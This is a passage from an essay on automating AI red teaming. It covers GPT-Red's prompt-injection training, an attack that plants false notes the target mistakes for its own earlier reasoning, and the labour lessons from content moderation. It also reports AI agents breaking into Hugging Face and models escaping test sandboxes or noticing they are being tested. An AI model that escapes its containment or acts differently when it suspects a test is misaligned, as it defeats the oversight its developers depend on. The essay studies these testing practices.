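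It is also unclear how many of the 401 jailbreaks a human reviewer would accept. The same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from China, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that judge models can report problems that don't exist or overrate real ones, and they present human review as the remedy, but they do not report how often a reviewer disagreed with the judge in this trial. Reading all 573 findings at one minute each would take more than nine hours, three times as long as the trial.

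Dheekonda and colleagues write that the trial directly validates the reduction "From Weeks to Hours" in their paper's title, but they measured only the time taken with the agent. Nobody tested Llama Scout for the same 68 goals with an older toolkit. The goals came from a data set Dreadnode had already prepared, so the three hours do not include choosing and writing them. In the paper's limitations section, they write more cautiously that a full assessment would take days, based on the company's internal experience, and that nobody has compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

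Microsoft made almost the same claim for PyRIT in 2024, also without a measured baseline. Two years later, Dheekonda and colleagues say that work with toolkits like PyRIT is slow and takes weeks. They also cite the higher success rate of automated work on Crucible, but much of that difference may come from who chose to automate.

The trial does show that one person can launch hundreds of varied attacks without programming, which is useful even if the actual saving is smaller than claimed.

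### What the laboratories had automated by late 2026

OpenAI went further than connecting existing attacks to an agent and trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, mostly through prompt injection. The attacker and a varied group of defending models trained against each other (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The attacker earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting and still finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. The training used about as much computing power as the main reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

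OpenAI then repeated part of the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's post, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the program succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. The human figure may understate what people can do, because the paper describes the comparison as one of average success rates, which would reflect people's typical attacks rather than their best. People succeeded in every scenario in Nasr and colleagues' contest, which counted a scenario as broken if any entrant broke it.

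Practice on the target also made a big difference. GPT-5.5, a general model without GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack without testing it, and much better when it could experiment on the target first. Contest entrants could try repeatedly too, but GPT-Red's practice tool can return details outsiders rarely see, such as how likely the target was to produce each word. Wallace and colleagues say their result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack.

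MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is not good at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers manage easily, and is not yet very good with images. OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack that a person invented and has it search for all the variations. GPT-Red has also discovered an attack itself, which plants false notes that the target mistakes for its own earlier reasoning. Outside researchers came up with a very similar attack at around the same time, for a hackathon that OpenAI organised.

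OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. More than 90% of a set of the strongest attacks worked against GPT-5, but fewer than 23% worked against GPT-5.6. The human attacks from the earlier contest no longer worked at all. The old attacks have therefore lost their value as a test, though the same people might well succeed if they tried again on the new model.

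By November, OpenAI was also using AI to test the barriers around its own research systems. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company concluded that it could not rely on isolation alone. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, get past security boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach. Few human teams could do this around the clock. But a failed escape is reassuring only if the models seriously tried to get out, so somebody has to check how hard they tried.

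Anthropic ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 that month. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Its outputs also raised the possibility of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict, so it also relies on outside testers, reviews of internal transcripts and other evidence. More scenarios would not solve that problem if the model could still recognise them as tests.

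People still did several jobs at both companies. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic tested the filters with an internal red team and an outside bug bounty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of this work produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for nearly any forbidden request.

Human experts also graded biological work that participants had done with the help of Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the experts' estimate that the participants' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The experts noticed that the model cited research of only superficial relevance and exaggerated how new its ideas were, faults that a test of speed alone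 would have missed.

OpenAI brought in outsiders to examine its methods as well as its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would get access to unreleased models, code, training data and staff. Transluce's job is to find gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use or to public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

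### Lower costs and the loss of practice

Supporters of automation argue that it cuts costs, spares people from seeing harmful material and allows broader testing. Zhang and colleagues replied in 2025, drawing on the history of content moderation. They want companies to judge automation by more than speed and volume, though they do not oppose it.

Social media companies hired moderators, often underpaid, to review posts, then decided that this cost too much and turned to automated filters. According to Zhang and colleagues, it is unclear whether the filters made moderation more effective, but the push to process more posts faster harmed the moderators who stayed. Many later left, and some brought class-action lawsuits over their working conditions. Zhang and colleagues fear that red teaming will repeat this history, and argue that tools should build testers' proficiency. For example, software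 could train recruits on material that gradually becomes more severe, or produce variations of an expert's prompt, as OpenAI now does with GPT-Red.

The case that automation lowers costs is strong for each additional attack but weaker for a whole testing programme. In the AIRTBench study, an AI agent's run at a puzzle cost a few dollars. But few organisations could afford to train something like GPT-Red, and anyone who uses a cheaper agent still has to pay people to check its findings. The Llama Scout trial gives neither the computing cost nor the time a careful review would take, so it cannot show how much each confirmed fault costs.

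There is less evidence about proficiency. The students in Park and colleagues' experiment submitted nearly all their AI-drafted reports unchanged, which fits the worry that people stop using their own judgement. But they worked with the agents only briefly, and no study in this literature seems to have followed testers for months to see whether they gained or lost skill.

The risk is greatest for beginners, who may need a first success of their own before they improve, as most of Kim and colleagues' testers did. If an agent handles all the easy attacks, beginners may have little chance to practise before they face the hard ones. An employer could avoid this by having recruits attack a system by hand first and then compare their results with the agent's. That would take time, so a company that cares only about efficiency would be unlikely to do it.

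### Exposure to harm and control over the work

The agent reduces one kind of exposure by removing most of the role-playing that worries Pendse and colleagues. In the Llama Scout trial, an AI model wrote the messages, so no tester had to pretend to want instructions for self-harm.

Automating the tests does not remove the need for people to read the results. The trial produced 232 findings that the system rated critical, including detailed instructions for self-harm, and a conscientious reviewer would probably start with those. Someone who used to spend an hour getting one harmful reply from a chatbot could now read dozens in the same time. Automation reduces total exposure to such material only if the company also limits how much each person reviews.

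Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection, that a company may remove testers' agency in the name of protecting them. They argue that the public came to see content moderators mainly as victims. This encouraged companies to automate the job instead of improving conditions or making better use of moderators' expertise. Some filters then wrongly flagged acceptable posts, including posts on LGBTQ+ subjects, which could give moderators more to review. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software handle obvious cases and leave doubtful ones to people, or turn realistic images into something like drawings so that reviewers can recognise the harm with less distress.

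Dreadnode's agent partly meets this objection because the tester sets the goals and can overrule any verdict. But if the trial's findings did include 152 refusals, a reviewer would have to dismiss many false alarms, much as moderators did. Testers also need time to read the evidence if they are to overrule verdicts effectively. One person reviewing all the findings within the three hours would have had about 19 seconds for each.

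### Scale and local knowledge

Zhang and colleagues argue that a method built for scale, to work everywhere, may not fit any particular place well. They prefer adaptability, the ability to respond to new threats and local circumstances. Their examples of poor fit from content moderation include filters that removed pictures of women breastfeeding and Facebook's failure to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar.

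They also argue that scalable testing relies on broad, predefined attacks. This was a fair criticism of earlier tools. In a post from the GPT-4 period, OpenAI acknowledged that automated red teamers often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that did not work. The criticism applies much less to GPT-Red. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine defending models, it learned to look for each model's own weaknesses, so attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

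But GPT-Red adapts to models, while Zhang and colleagues are mainly concerned with adapting to people. The program learns from rewards, which are easiest to define for prompt injection, where a computer can check whether private data left the system or a file disappeared. For harmful answers, OpenAI uses written scoring guides. If a guide does not mention caste, the program earns no reward for drawing out caste prejudice. The Indian experts contributed that category in Singapore's 2024 exercise. Dreadnode's agent can translate a goal into another language, but translating it does not add a missing category.

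Using human testers does not guarantee local knowledge either. The Chinese testers who worked through keyword lists had instructions that left them little room to look for anything else, and a well-designed agent might have searched more widely. It is better to compare a program with people who have the freedom and knowledge to change what they test for, and Zhang and colleagues propose combining the two. The large laboratories already do this to some extent, though much of the public information about their human testers concerns experts in security and biology, not people who know a particular community.

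### The people behind the automated tests

Gillespie and colleagues warn that automation can make the remaining human work "even more invisible" and divert money from the well-being of those who do it. They reject the idea that this labour is temporary, because they doubt that software can fully take over human judgements about disputed and changing subjects. They add that people are doing the work now, even if software could one day take it over.

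Gray Swan's business supports the first part of the warning. The company sells an automated attacker, Shade, which it trains on data from its contests. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that about 15,000 people use the contest site and that Gray Swan regards their data as its advantage. One participant, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over almost a year, or less than $10 per challenge. He started for fun and had a well-paid job, so this is not necessarily exploitation. But customers who watch Shade attack a product don't see the people whose attempts helped train it.

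OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives computing time but not the outside testers' hours, so it could also leave readers thinking that machines did almost all the work.

The claim about diverted money is harder to test, since companies do not publish what they spend on testers' well-being. Job losses among contractors do not settle the question, because none of the reported reasons for Covalen's cuts was a switch to automated red teaming. Anthropic's salaries for red team engineers and Gray Swan's continuing prizes suggest that some human testers are still in demand. The people most likely to be overlooked are those who label replies, check judge models or supply examples, because their work becomes part of a tool.

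GPT-Red also weakens the broader argument that red teaming will always need people. Software has taken over a large share of the search for prompt injections, and nothing in the 2026 evidence suggests it will stop there. Gillespie and colleagues have a stronger case about contested judgements. Even if a model could perfectly predict how a panel of lawyers or parents would rate a reply, a company would still have to decide whose opinion should count, and somebody would have to be accountable for that decision.

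### How far the comparison with moderation goes

Gillespie and colleagues point out that red-teaming and content moderation both deal with violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm and child abuse. In both, companies first relied on their own engineers' sense of what was harmful, then passed work to outside vendors and kept much of it secret. Early moderation teams often underestimated harm to women and minorities, and a red team can make the same mistake when it writes goals for an agent.

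Automation also makes red teaming more like content moderation. A tester who reviews an agent's output classifies a queue of disturbing material, much as a moderator does, and no longer has to play a wrongdoer. Research on moderators' trauma may therefore apply better to these reviewers than to traditional red teamers.

Red-team review is less urgent than content moderation. Users keep posting whether or not a platform has enough moderators, and each harmful post that stays up can hurt someone. A red team generates the material it reviews, so it can run fewer attacks, combine duplicates or have people check a sample without leaving anything harmful in public. Companies therefore have less excuse for imposing quotas on reviewers, although a release date can create the same pressure.

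Mistakes also have different consequences in moderation and red teaming. A filter that wrongly deletes a post silences someone, while a failed automated attack uses only a little computing time, and one confirmed success among thousands of failures can still be valuable. This makes red teaming better suited to automation than moderation is, at least in the search for attacks that work. A success can also help developers fix a whole class of faults, as OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 suggests, whereas removing a post does not prevent the next one.

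The lesson from moderation is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues write only that early automation "potentially contributed" to harsher treatment of moderators. Fast growth, low pay and outsourcing could have caused much of the same harm without automated filters.
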